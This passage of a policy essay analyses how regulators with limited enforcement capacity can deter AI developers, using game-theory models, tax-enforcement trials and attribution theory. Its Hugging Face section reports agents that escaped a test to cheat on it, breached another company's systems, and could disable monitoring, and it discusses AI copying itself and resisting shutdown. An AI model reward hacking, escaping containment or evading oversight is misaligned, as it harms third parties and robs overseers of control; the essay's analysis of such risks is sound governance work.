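| D, A, B, C | All four | D |
| A, D, B, C | B, C and D | D |
| A, B, C, D | D | D |
| Random | D alone, or all four | D, or any one of the four |

The government punishes D in every period under all three announced orders. Putting D last therefore doesn't reduce its punishment, and it gets the other three to comply. D also makes random enforcement more fragile. Without D, a company complies unless both of the others break the rule, but when D always breaks it, one more breach is enough to make breaking it worthwhile for the rest. B is careless and might commit that breach by accident.

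The government should start with developers that a threat can deter, even if it trusts another developer less. This assumes that the government sees every breach and knows who committed it, and that the penalty exceeds the gain for whichever deterrable developer it targets first. It also assumes that each case takes the same effort and that punishing the least trusted developer would not stop its project.

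The last assumption matters most. If the government could halt a dangerous project at D, not just make it more expensive, and that project could do far more harm than a skipped test at A, the government should deal with D first even if the others then misbehave. Often it can do both, because trade officials and diplomats handle sanctions against D while inspectors watch the domestic companies. The choice is harder when both tasks need the same experts, as at CAISI, which tests American models and also assesses foreign ones.

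### Concentrated sanctions

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) studies dynamic concentration, a strategy in which an authority focuses on a small group of offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to add more people to the group. Kleiman and Kilmer tested the strategy with game theory and Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with random variation. They found that concentrated sanctions could move offenders from high violation rates to low ones with less punishment than random enforcement needed, especially when warnings came first.

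Kleiman's book on the subject contains a similar model, which samil's *Crime - punishment simulator* turns into a computer program. Each week some people on probation break a rule, and their probation officer can punish at most eight of them. People who get away with it become more likely to break the rule again, while those the officer punishes become less likely to. Suppose 40 people break the rule in a week. If the officer picks eight at random, four out of five offenders get away with it. If the officer instead concentrates on a group in which about eight people break the rule, the officer can punish all of them, making everyone who broke the rule in that group less likely to do it again. The other 32 still go unpunished, so their behaviour may get worse before the officer reaches them.

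The results of such simulations depend on assumptions about how people learn. A company with a legal department may learn differently from a person on probation, because it can study other companies' cases and change its behavior before it has been caught.

Warnings reduce how often an authority has to punish. If offenders first learn of the threat when they are punished, the authority has already used some of its limited capacity. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of programmes that concentrate on particular offenders, also treats a direct and explicit message to them as a key element. Warning AI developers is easier than warning street gangs, since a regulator can write directly to four chief executives.

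A government can also concentrate on a particular offence or period instead of a particular offender. Operation Ceasefire, which began in Boston in the 1990s, did both. According to *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020), the police promised to concentrate on the first gangs to commit a murder after a certain date, so no gang wanted to be first. The paper cites a study of more than 20 years of evidence from dozens of cities, which found that such programmes significantly affected homicide rates.

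An AI regulator could promise to assign its whole staff to the first company that hides an accident after 1 March. Because the promise names no company in advance, companies would find it harder to complain of favouritism. But it should cover only developers that the threat can deter. Otherwise, a developer that would hide accidents anyway would be the first offender and would occupy the whole staff.

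### When some developers break the rules by accident

Even a company that wants to comply may fail. Chassang and colleagues allow for this in a model of tax collection, where some people can't pay. Suppose 20 of 100 taxpayers can't pay, and the government can audit only 10 people, working down a published list. About ten of the first 50 people on the list can't pay, and they use up all the audits. The rest of the first 50 pay because they would face an audit if they refused. The bottom 50 don't pay because no audits are left for them.

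If the government can audit a share *α* of people and a share *q* can't comply, the threat covers the first *α* / *q* of the list. When *α* is at least *q*, everyone who can comply does. These results are exact only for very large groups.

People differ in how likely they are to comply and in how much work they cause. The government does best to rank them, from highest to lowest, by

(1 − *q*) × *H* / (*q* × *λ*),

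where *H* is what it gains when a person complies and *λ* is the effort of acting against that person. The formula can serve as a rough guide for developers. In the following example, *H* is 1 for each of them and *q* is the chance that a developer will break the rule even if punishment is certain.

| Developer | *q* | Effort per case, *λ* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| C, evasive | 10% | 3 | 3 |
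| B, careless | 30% | 1 | 2.3 |
| D, under a rival government | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Developer C, which is evasive, ranks ahead of developer B, which is careless, because C breaks rules on purpose and would mostly stop if punishment were certain. If a case against C took five times as much effort as one against B, C's score would fall to 1.8 and B would rank first. If C's compliance prevented twice as much harm, its score would double.

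### What happened in the laboratory

Chassang and colleagues tested announced orders in an online experiment with 20 sessions of 40 people, who played in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points, and all but two in each group could settle for a smaller amount, which rose from 80 to 92 points over 30 seconds. At the end, the experimenters audited two of the players who hadn't settled and took the full 100 points from each.

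| What the players knew | Share of those able to settle who did |
|---|---|
| Audits would be random | 47.7% |
| Their place in the audit order | 54.4% |
| The order and how many in the group had settled | 59.6% |
| All of this, plus their current place after others had settled | 66.6% |

Announcing the order raised compliance, but even with the most information it fell well short of the nearly 100 percent that the theory predicts for large groups. Most people don't reason through many steps of what others will do. Players who could see their current place in the order didn't reason any further than the rest, but their decision was easier once they saw that they were next. A regulator should therefore keep telling each developer where it stands in the order, instead of publishing a list once and leaving companies to work out the consequences.

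Under random audits, groups didn't divide into mostly compliant and mostly non-compliant ones. This is only weak evidence against the theory of two outcomes, because the experiment's prices made it a poor test. Even if every other player who could settle did so, someone who refused would be one of three candidates for two audits and would expect to lose 67 points, less than the lowest settlement price of 80. A player who cared only about the average result would always have refused. Nearly half settled anyway, perhaps because they disliked risk or thought they ought to pay. Companies may give more weight to the expected loss.

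### A trial with real taxpayers

The same three economists then tried a version of the idea in Jesús María, a district of Lima. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports on 13,432 people and businesses that were late with their property taxes in 2021. The district could send thousands of legal warnings a month but seize money from only about 400 bank accounts.

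For half of the taxpayers, chosen at random, the tax authority followed its usual practice of warning most of them at once, waiting, and then seizing money mainly from those who owed the most. In the other half, it told the 400 highest-ranked taxpayers that it would seize their money unless they paid by a deadline, on average six weeks away. It gave the next 400 up to 12 weeks and told the rest only that they could move up the list. As people paid, others took their places.

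The district seized money 533 times in the group with priorities and 531 times in the other. Over five months it collected 9.2 percent more tax from the group with priorities, or 7.5 percent more after the researchers corrected for large payments. It also sent that group about a third as many notices and legal warnings.

Taxpayers at the top of the list became much more likely to pay. Those in the next group became slightly more likely to pay, and those at the bottom slightly less. A ranking that frightens the companies at the top can also lead those at the bottom to conclude that they are safe for now.

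Timing also mattered. In an example from Kapon and colleagues, a city can seize money from only 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60 percent pay, it collects from 150 in the same period and can still seize money from the 20 who refuse each round. A government with one enforcement team can't safely copy this by threatening two AI companies at once. If each independently has a 60 percent chance of complying, there is a 16 percent chance that both refuse and the government can't punish them both.

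Deadlines that are too short also waste enforcement capacity. If B needs three months to repair its monitoring and the regulator allows three weeks, the regulator will use its one punishment on a company that was trying to comply.

### Keeping worse breaches costlier

Marginal deterrence means punishing worse breaches more severely than lesser ones, so that a company that has broken one rule still has a reason not to break a more important one. A regulator with few staff may want to impose the maximum penalty for every breach, to make up for the low chance of catching anyone. But a company that already faces the maximum for reporting an accident late faces no further penalty for hiding it.

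Suppose a company gains 3 by reporting an accident late and 5 by hiding it. The penalty for hiding it is 10, and the company is equally likely to be punished for either breach. The table shows what the company expects to gain or lose.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty for lateness | Reporting late | Hiding | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | −1 | +1 | Hides the accident |
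| 40% | 4 | +1.4 | +1 | Reports late |
| 60% | 10 | −3 | −1 | Reports on time |
| 60% | 4 | +0.6 | −1 | Reports late |

Reducing the penalty for reporting an accident late helps when enforcement is overstretched and a company would otherwise hide the accident. It does harm when enforcement already works, because a company that would have reported on time now reports late.

Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, reach a similar result in a more general model. Two potential offenders each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe one. The authority can punish only one of them and investigates whichever looks worse, based on imperfect evidence. When a high and a low level of crime are both stable and the high one prevails, reducing the penalty for the moderate crime by the right amount always lowers crime. When the low one prevails, the reduction often raises crime,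 particularly if the authority's evidence is poor.

A lower penalty for lateness can even lead two companies that were hiding accidents to report on time. While one company hides an accident, investigators will probably go after it, so the other is tempted to stop hiding and report late, which carries little risk. But if both report late, investigators are equally likely to choose either, so lateness becomes riskier for each. That can be enough to make both report on time.

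Bond and Hagerty also find that extra investigators can increase severe crime. Suppose a company would gain 4.5 by reporting an accident late and 7 by hiding it, and the penalty for either breach is 10. With few investigators, the chance of punishment is 20 percent for lateness and 50 percent for hiding. The company reports late, because its expected gain is 2.5 from lateness and 2 from hiding. More investigators raise the chances of punishment to 40 and 60 percent. The expected gain is now 0.5 from lateness and 1 from hiding, so the company hides the accident. In their model, better information about whom to investigate doesn't have this drawback when the low-crime outcome prevails. An AI regulator might therefore do better to spend extra money on technical monitoring or whistleblower channels than on more people to pursue cases.

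Announcing the order in which companies will be punished can also weaken marginal deterrence. If the regulator always punished A before C, C could hide a major accident without risk whenever A had filed a form late. The regulator should use the order only to choose between breaches of similar seriousness, and should always punish more serious breaches first.

### When punishing one developer deters the next

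Developers also judge from past punishments how determined the government is. The economist Reinhard Selten examined this kind of reputation in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). In his example, a chain store with branches in 20 towns faces one potential competitor in each, one town after another. If a competitor enters, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market.

In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it shares the market. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there couldn't change what happens in the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share as well. The same reasoning works back to the first town, so every competitor enters, even though it seems that the chain should fight the first few to frighten off the rest. Selten called this a paradox because he found the logic correct but didn't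 expect a sensible chain store to follow it.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). They supposed that competitors can't rule out that the chain prefers to fight. Even a chain that would rather not fight then has a reason to do so early on, because competitors may mistake it for one that prefers to.

Suppose the chain store is a government that loses something each time it punishes, and the competitors are developers that decide one after another whether to skip a test. Each gains 4 by skipping it and faces a penalty of 10, so it complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 40 percent. Only a tough government would punish the last developer, so that developer complies if it thinks the government is more than 40 percent likely to be tough. A lower probability is enough to deter earlier developers, because even a reluctant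 government might punish them to protect its reputation. With *n* decisions left, the threshold is 0.4 to the power of *n*. This assumes that the government gains more from deterring a later developer than it loses by punishing one.

| Decisions left, including this one | Chance of a tough government needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 1% |

Suppose three developers think there is a 10 percent chance that the government is tough. The first complies and the second breaks the rule. If the government doesn't punish the second, the third learns that the government isn't tough and breaks the rule too. If the government does punish the second, the third raises its estimate to 40 percent and is close to complying.

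A punishment therefore deters others best when the government still has many enforcement decisions ahead. It works less well near the end of a government's term or shortly before a temporary law expires, unless developers expect enforcement to stay equally firm afterwards. The other developers also have to know about the punishment and consider it relevant to their own case. A fine on a small start-up is little evidence that the government would punish a company whose models its own ministries use, and D can likewise infer little from a fine on A.

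Limited capacity can reverse the deterrent effect of punishing one developer. If punishing developer A ties up the only enforcement team for two years, developers B and C learn that the government is willing to punish but can't punish them during that time. The government should keep some capacity in reserve, or settle the case against A quickly, before it relies on A's example to deter the others.

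### From many small offenders to a few powerful companies

The theory requires less reasoning from developers than from taxpayers. C has to think only three steps ahead to see that A and B will comply, and it can pay lawyers and economists to work this out. A government can also explain the order to four companies in person. In the laboratory, some players had nine others ahead of them and only 30 seconds to decide.

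But with only a few companies, the government can't rely on averages. If three careless developers each have a 20 percent chance of breaking a rule by accident, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will do so and use up the government's only punishment. Chassang and colleagues note the same weakness in small groups of taxpayers, where chance can exhaust the audits before the end of the list. A single breach by a frontier AI developer could also do far more harm than an unpaid tax bill, so the government can't always let one developer misbehave while it deals with the others.

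Powerful companies can also make punishment slower and more expensive. A taxpayer in Lima can do little once the bank receives an order, but an AI developer can go to court for years. Under the ranking formula, a developer that makes its case harder moves down the list and becomes less likely to be punished. A government that followed the formula mechanically would therefore encourage companies to obstruct enforcement. It can reduce this incentive by making a company that loses in court pay for the investigation.

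Companies may also cooperate to get around the order of punishment. Suppose the government has promised to punish A first. If A, B and C all skip the test, A gains 4 and loses 10, while B and C each gain 4 and lose nothing. B and C could pay A 6 to cover its net loss and still keep 2 between them. An open payment would be easy to prosecute, but the companies might share legal costs or compensate A through a business deal. Such a scheme would be very hard for thousands of taxpayers to organise.

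A second enforcement team would solve several of these problems in the example. If the government could punish two companies, the conspirators would gain 12 and lose 20. The government could also use one team to pursue D and keep the other for A, B and C, who would then comply even if D came first in the order. A city with 13,432 late taxpayers can't realistically hire enough staff to pursue them all, but a government that oversees four developers may find it easier to hire a second team than to perfect the order in which it uses the first.

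## Uncertain blame and measures that work against each other

An order of punishment is useful only if the government can establish who caused an attack or accident, which is called attribution. After an attack on a computer network, the government may have several suspects and no proof. If attribution fails, the culprit escapes, and the government may punish an innocent developer instead.

### How one suspect gives cover to another

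*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically. Several potential attackers face one defender. In each round, at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, meaning all its evidence about whether an attack occurred and who carried it out. The signal is noisy, so the defender may miss an attack, react to a false alarm or suspect the wrong attacker. It can retaliate against one or more suspects, or do nothing.

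The defender wants to punish only the guilty. Write *B* for what it gains by punishing a guilty suspect and *W* for what it loses by punishing an innocent one. It retaliates against a suspect when

chance that the suspect is guilty > *W* / (*W* + *B*).

If *B* is 6 and *W* is 4, the threshold is 40 percent.

Suppose the suspects are C, an evasive company, and D, a developer backed by a rival. Both have the same number of opportunities to attack, and each attacks in 10 percent of them. If the government has no evidence about who carried out an attack, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. The government retaliates against both, which gives both a reason to hold back. Now D becomes more aggressive and attacks in 30 percent of its opportunities. D is now responsible for three of every four attacks, so the probability that C is guilty falls to 25 percent. The government no longer deters C,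 although C's behavior hasn't changed.

| D's attack rate | C's attack rate | Suspicion of D | Suspicion of C | Whom the government punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | Both |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 25% | D |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 40% | D |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% | Both |

C can double its attacks before it has to worry again. Its extra attacks also take some suspicion off D, which may make D bolder still. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government can't deter its adversaries one at a time. They criticise the 2018 American defence strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, because that encourages other attackers, whose attacks then make China and Russia less suspect.

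A threshold of 40 percent can lead the government to punish an innocent suspect along with the guilty one, because suspicion of both can exceed 40 percent. A court would demand much more certainty, but even with a higher threshold, whether C is punished can depend on how often D attacks. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent, and investigators find a clue that is three times as likely to appear if C is guilty as if D is. If both attack at the same rate, the clue raises suspicion of C from 50 to 75 percent, and the government punishes C. If D attacks three times as often as C, the same clue raises suspicion of C only from 25 to 50 percent, and the government doesn't punish it.

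This resembles the problem of an overstretched enforcement team, where one developer's breach also makes the next breach safer. With an overstretched team, full compliance and no compliance can both be equilibria. This model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others. If all of them double their attacks, none becomes less suspect. A temporary crackdown can permanently restore compliance when the problem is too few staff, but it would have no lasting effect here.

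### Evidence that strengthens or weakens deterrence

Governments often assume that better attribution means better deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that this depends on which mistakes the new evidence removes.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| The government detects attacks it used to miss and always identifies the culprit | Strengthens it |
| The government detects more attacks, and identifies culprits as well as before | Strengthens it |
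| False alarms become rarer | Strengthens it |
| The government misses attacks that it used to notice but attribute too poorly to punish | Strengthens it |
| The government detects more attacks, but their culprits are especially hard to identify | Can weaken it |
| The government refines evidence that was already strong enough to justify retaliation | Can weaken it |

A case from 1998 helps explain the fourth row, which may seem odd. While the United States was preparing for possible military action over Iraq, attacks on its military computers appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. If such mistakes made American officials reluctant to respond to a real Iraqi attack, they would have been better off not detecting the teenagers' attacks.

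An invented example shows how detecting more attacks can backfire. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but one kind of evidence appears only after Saudi attacks, so Iran can safely retaliate against Saudi Arabia when it sees that evidence. Iran later learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss produce the same evidence as Saudi ones. That evidence now means only a 38 percent chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Evidence against Israel becomes less reliable too, because more of it comes from Saudi attacks, and Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt drops to 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries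 attack whenever they can.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the US retaliates when attacks seem to come from North Korean servers, although some of these are false alarms. Its analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, but they can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they don't find it, they become less sure that North Korea was responsible, so the US retaliates less often. With the numbers in an earlier draft, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2018), the attacker strikes 33 percent of the time instead of 25.

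An AI regulator could make the same mistake. It might require developers to put an identifying marker on all internet traffic from their agents. Marked attacks would be easy to attribute. But if officials came to expect the marker, they might hesitate to act after an unmarked attack, which would help a developer whose agents had removed it. The regulator should therefore keep acting on evidence it considered sufficient before the marker existed.

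### When to hold back

A government that decides how to respond only after an attack tends to be too lenient. By then it can't prevent that attack, so it doesn't consider how a firm policy would have deterred attacks. In the model, every attacker strikes less often if the defender can commit to its responses in advance.

But a government may do better to retaliate less often when the evidence is weak, because once threats deter most real attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. The government should also toughen its policy most towards the attackers it can best deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. The same advice applies when enforcement staff are limited.

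*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender that cannot reliably identify who attacked it can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate.

A government that shows forbearance can still take mild measures. Asking a suspect for its records does little harm to an innocent company, so *W* is low. If *W* is 1 and *B* is 9, a 10 percent suspicion is enough to justify asking. Suspending an innocent company's models does far more harm. If *W* is 16 and *B* is 4, the government should wait until it is more than 80 percent sure the company is guilty.

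However, Baliga and colleagues find that gaining a milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, while gaining one more severe than any existing one always helps the defender. For example, a government may settle for the mild response when it would otherwise have used a severe one. A request for records should be a step towards a penalty and shouldn't replace it.

Some attackers also plant false evidence. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was easy to blame because it already had a reputation for such attacks. In an extension of the model, attackers prefer to imitate others that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. For the same reason, attackers could find it useful to imitate a company that has publicly admitted several escapes by its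 agents. If D's backers imitated A's agents, they might avoid blame and also get A suspended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Most dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the recorded attack come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

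| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it makes repairs and then resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the attack, spending about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
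| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

For four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI had not connected the attack to its agents. A government that judged by past behaviour might have suspected state hackers or criminals, because an attack by a company's escaped test agents had little precedent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A government that retaliated against a foreign state in those four days would have punished the wrong party.

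OpenAI made the connection through its own monitoring and investigation. Attribution in other cases may depend just as heavily on the developer's cooperation, which gives a government another reason not to discourage honest reports. When one company admits its accidents, it also becomes easier to tell who caused the rest. Suppose careful company A and evasive company C each cause ten accidents a year in other companies' systems. A admits nine and C admits none. C caused ten of the 11 accidents that nobody admits, so the probability that C caused any one of them is 91 percent. If the government then punishes A so harshly that A stops reporting, that probability falls to 50 percent.

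OpenAI's delays are stronger evidence of poor control than of bad intentions. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity eight days later. It disclosed the incident one day after it made the connection. But the signs in late May make the first delay look worse. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed such signs, though only ignoring them would be evidence of bad intentions.

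The independent report can't settle which of the two happened. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May. The report does check the scale of the attack. It found that roughly 700 agents took part, a figure OpenAI accepted, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

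### Who was responsible

No one has shown that a person ordered the attack. OpenAI says that no human directed the agents and that they were mainly trying to cheat on a difficult cybersecurity test. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

People did decide how to run the test. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the attack, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that the main model's training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have contributed to its behaviour in the test.

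California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. Both accounts can be true, since a company can be responsible for unsafe conditions even if nobody intended the result and its competitors have similar problems. The allegations have not been tested in court.

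The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had publicly reported only 27. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. The gap may be harmless if the unpublished incidents were trivial, but several serious ones among them would be evidence of concealment. A high count also doesn't by itself show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

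California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe only $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state considers illegal, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Still, the most useful part of the lawsuit may be its request for a court order changing how OpenAI works, because that would impose safeguards directly.

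Others have mostly asked for information or changes in conduct. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A public interest law group had already sued in September, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and asking a court to stop them from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models did (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*).

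### Four sources of harm

A government needs to know how the harm came about as well as who caused it. The same damage could come from a developer's choice, an accident, a thief who stole a model, or an AI system outside human control, and threats work differently in each case.

| Source of harm | Example | Whom a threat can influence | Safeguards that work without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | C hides a dangerous test result | C's managers | Tests by someone other than C |
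| Accident | B's agents escape from a badly isolated test | B's managers, when they decide on precautions | Isolation, monitoring, automatic shutdown |
| Theft | D's backers steal A's model and use it | The thieves, if the government can identify them; A, if it could have prevented the theft | Limits on who can copy the model |
| AI outside human control | A system copies itself and resists shutdown | Perhaps nobody, once it has escaped | Isolation beforehand, emergency teams afterwards |

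Threats can reduce accidents by making precautions worthwhile. Suppose better isolation costs B 2 and cuts the chance of an escape from 10 to 4 percent, and an escape does 100 of damage. The isolation prevents an average loss of 6, so B would buy it if B always had to pay for the damage. If the government can trace only one escape in four to B, the isolation saves B just 1.5, so B doesn't buy it. A rule that requires the isolation works even if the government can't trace any escapes, as long as inspectors check that the isolation is in place.

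Theft makes attribution harder because an attack with A's stolen model may look like A's work. Punishing A for the attack would be a mistake, though the government might still penalise it for poor security. Such a penalty has limited use because no company can currently keep out the most capable state hackers.

Deterrence is hardest against a system that has permanently escaped human control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that sanctions, legal liability and even force may stop working once a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The researchers call for close monitoring and emergency teams prepared in advance. They also want more secrecy about how humans detect malicious behaviour, because developers now train AI on public descriptions of those methods. They fear that AI could make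 attribution impossible by helping to create hard-to-trace weapons or spreading false information about who used them.

OpenAI's agents didn't reach that point. They ran on computers that the company could control, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its monitoring detected them. But the margin for error may be small. The Associated Press reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Safeguards against an AI system therefore have to be out of that system's reach.

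### Remedies that create other problems

A measure against one of these dangers can make another worse.

| Measure | What it is meant to reduce | What it can make worse | When this is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing only careful developers | Accidents and loss of control at those developers | Careless developers may get ahead | The delay is longer than the careful developers' lead |
| Secrecy | Theft | Outsiders find fewer faults and less concealment | The secrecy covers incidents and test results as well as the model |
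| Backing one domestic leader | The danger of falling behind a rival | The rival may fear domination; the government may hesitate to punish the leader | The rival can't tell what the support is for |
| Heavy penalties for reported accidents | Carelessness | Developers hide accidents, which makes blame harder to establish | Hidden accidents are unlikely to come to light |
| Publishing complete records of an attack | Concealment | Others may copy the attack | The records contain usable methods |

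The claim that slowing careful firms advances careless ones depends on why finishing first matters. Suppose developer A has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its next system and developer C has a 20 percent chance. Delaying A for more testing cuts its chance to 5 percent. If each system is a separate danger, the overall risk is the chance that at least one developer loses control. If the first system determines everything, perhaps because it gives its owner a decisive lead, only the first developer's risk matters.

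| What matters | No delay | Delay shorter than A's lead | Delay longer than A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that at least one system escapes | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| The chance that the first system escapes | 10% | 5% | 20% |

Delaying A makes things worse only in the bottom right cell. In the top row, C's system would be equally dangerous whether or not A finished first, so the extra testing helps. That benefit could disappear if C attracted A's customers and investors and became more reckless. If C's chance of losing control rose to 25 percent, the chance that at least one system escapes would be about 29 percent, slightly higher than with no delay.

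In 2026, OpenAI postponed some of its most advanced training after the attack, and Anthropic later delayed its next model until January, but delays of a few weeks are weak evidence either way about what would happen in a long one. A government can avoid most of the problem at home by slowing A, B and C together, though D could still catch up.

Secrecy meant to prevent theft reduces outside scrutiny only if it hides what outsiders need to see. Outsiders can test a model even if staff can't copy it. After the attack, OpenAI announced tighter control over access to its models' weights, but it also published a technical report and allowed an independent review. The main limit on that review was the period it covered, which OpenAI had chosen. A company can often publish information about its accidents without making its models easier to steal.

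The conflict is more serious for detailed records like those Delangue requested, because they could help outsiders understand the attack but also help attackers repeat it. A government can reduce it by giving the full records to a few vetted reviewers and publishing their conclusions. The reviewers have to be free to choose which dates and documents to examine, or the company could use security as an excuse to hide its mistakes.

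Backing a domestic leader could plausibly alarm a rival, but the evidence for this is mainly forecasts. The Los Alamos researchers warn that a lead of several months could give a state a massive strategic advantage, and that this "AI gap" could prompt attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure. A rival's reaction would depend on what it thinks the leader will do with the advantage. A subsidy for medical research is less threatening than a secret military project, but the same chips and models may serve both.

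Backing a leading developer could also make a government reluctant to punish it. California's budget has benefited greatly from AI, and the Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. California still sued OpenAI, so economic dependence doesn't always prevent enforcement. But a state attorney general doesn't rely on OpenAI to stay ahead of a foreign rival, as a national government might.

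A national government could reduce both dangers by paying for the leader's security instead of its next training run. That would make theft harder without directly making the leader's models more powerful. A rival that relies on sabotage as its last defence might still object, because better security would also keep out its saboteurs.

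## Promises to developers that comply

Better evidence about who caused an accident makes a government less likely to punish an innocent developer, but it doesn't give developers a reason to comply if they expect to suffer whatever they do. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work on nuclear strategy shaped much of coercion theory, pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A threat of this kind includes a promise not to punish those who comply, and the target has to believe both the threat and the promise.

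### When complying pays

As with fines for skipping a safety test, a developer complies only if the penalty times the reduction in its chance of punishment exceeds what it loses by complying. For example, a developer might face a penalty of 10, lose 4 by complying, and have a 90 percent chance of punishment if it refuses. If complying lowers that chance to 10 percent, it saves the developer 8 on average, so the developer complies. If complying lowers the chance only to 60 percent, it saves 3 on average, so the developer refuses.

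In the second case, the government could not fix the problem by making punishment for defiance certain, because complying would then save the developer only 4, the same as the cost of complying. A higher penalty could work, but a developer that expects heavy punishment even when it complies might leave the market.

### The assurance dilemma

Governments often find that promise hard to make. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a state's threats more believable tend to make its promises less believable. A government that can ruin a company overnight can make a frightening threat, but the company can see that the government would still have that power after the company complied. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*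 that whether a target believes the promise depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

Pauly gives the example of WannaCry, a 2017 computer virus that locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars to unlock each one. Nobody doubted that the hackers could do harm, but victims had little reason to think that paying would bring their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

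A promise can fail when a government ties several demands to one punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, other countries pressed South Africa to give up nuclear weapons and end apartheid. According to Pauly, its leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Schelling noticed something similar in his children, who defied him once they saw he was already angry.

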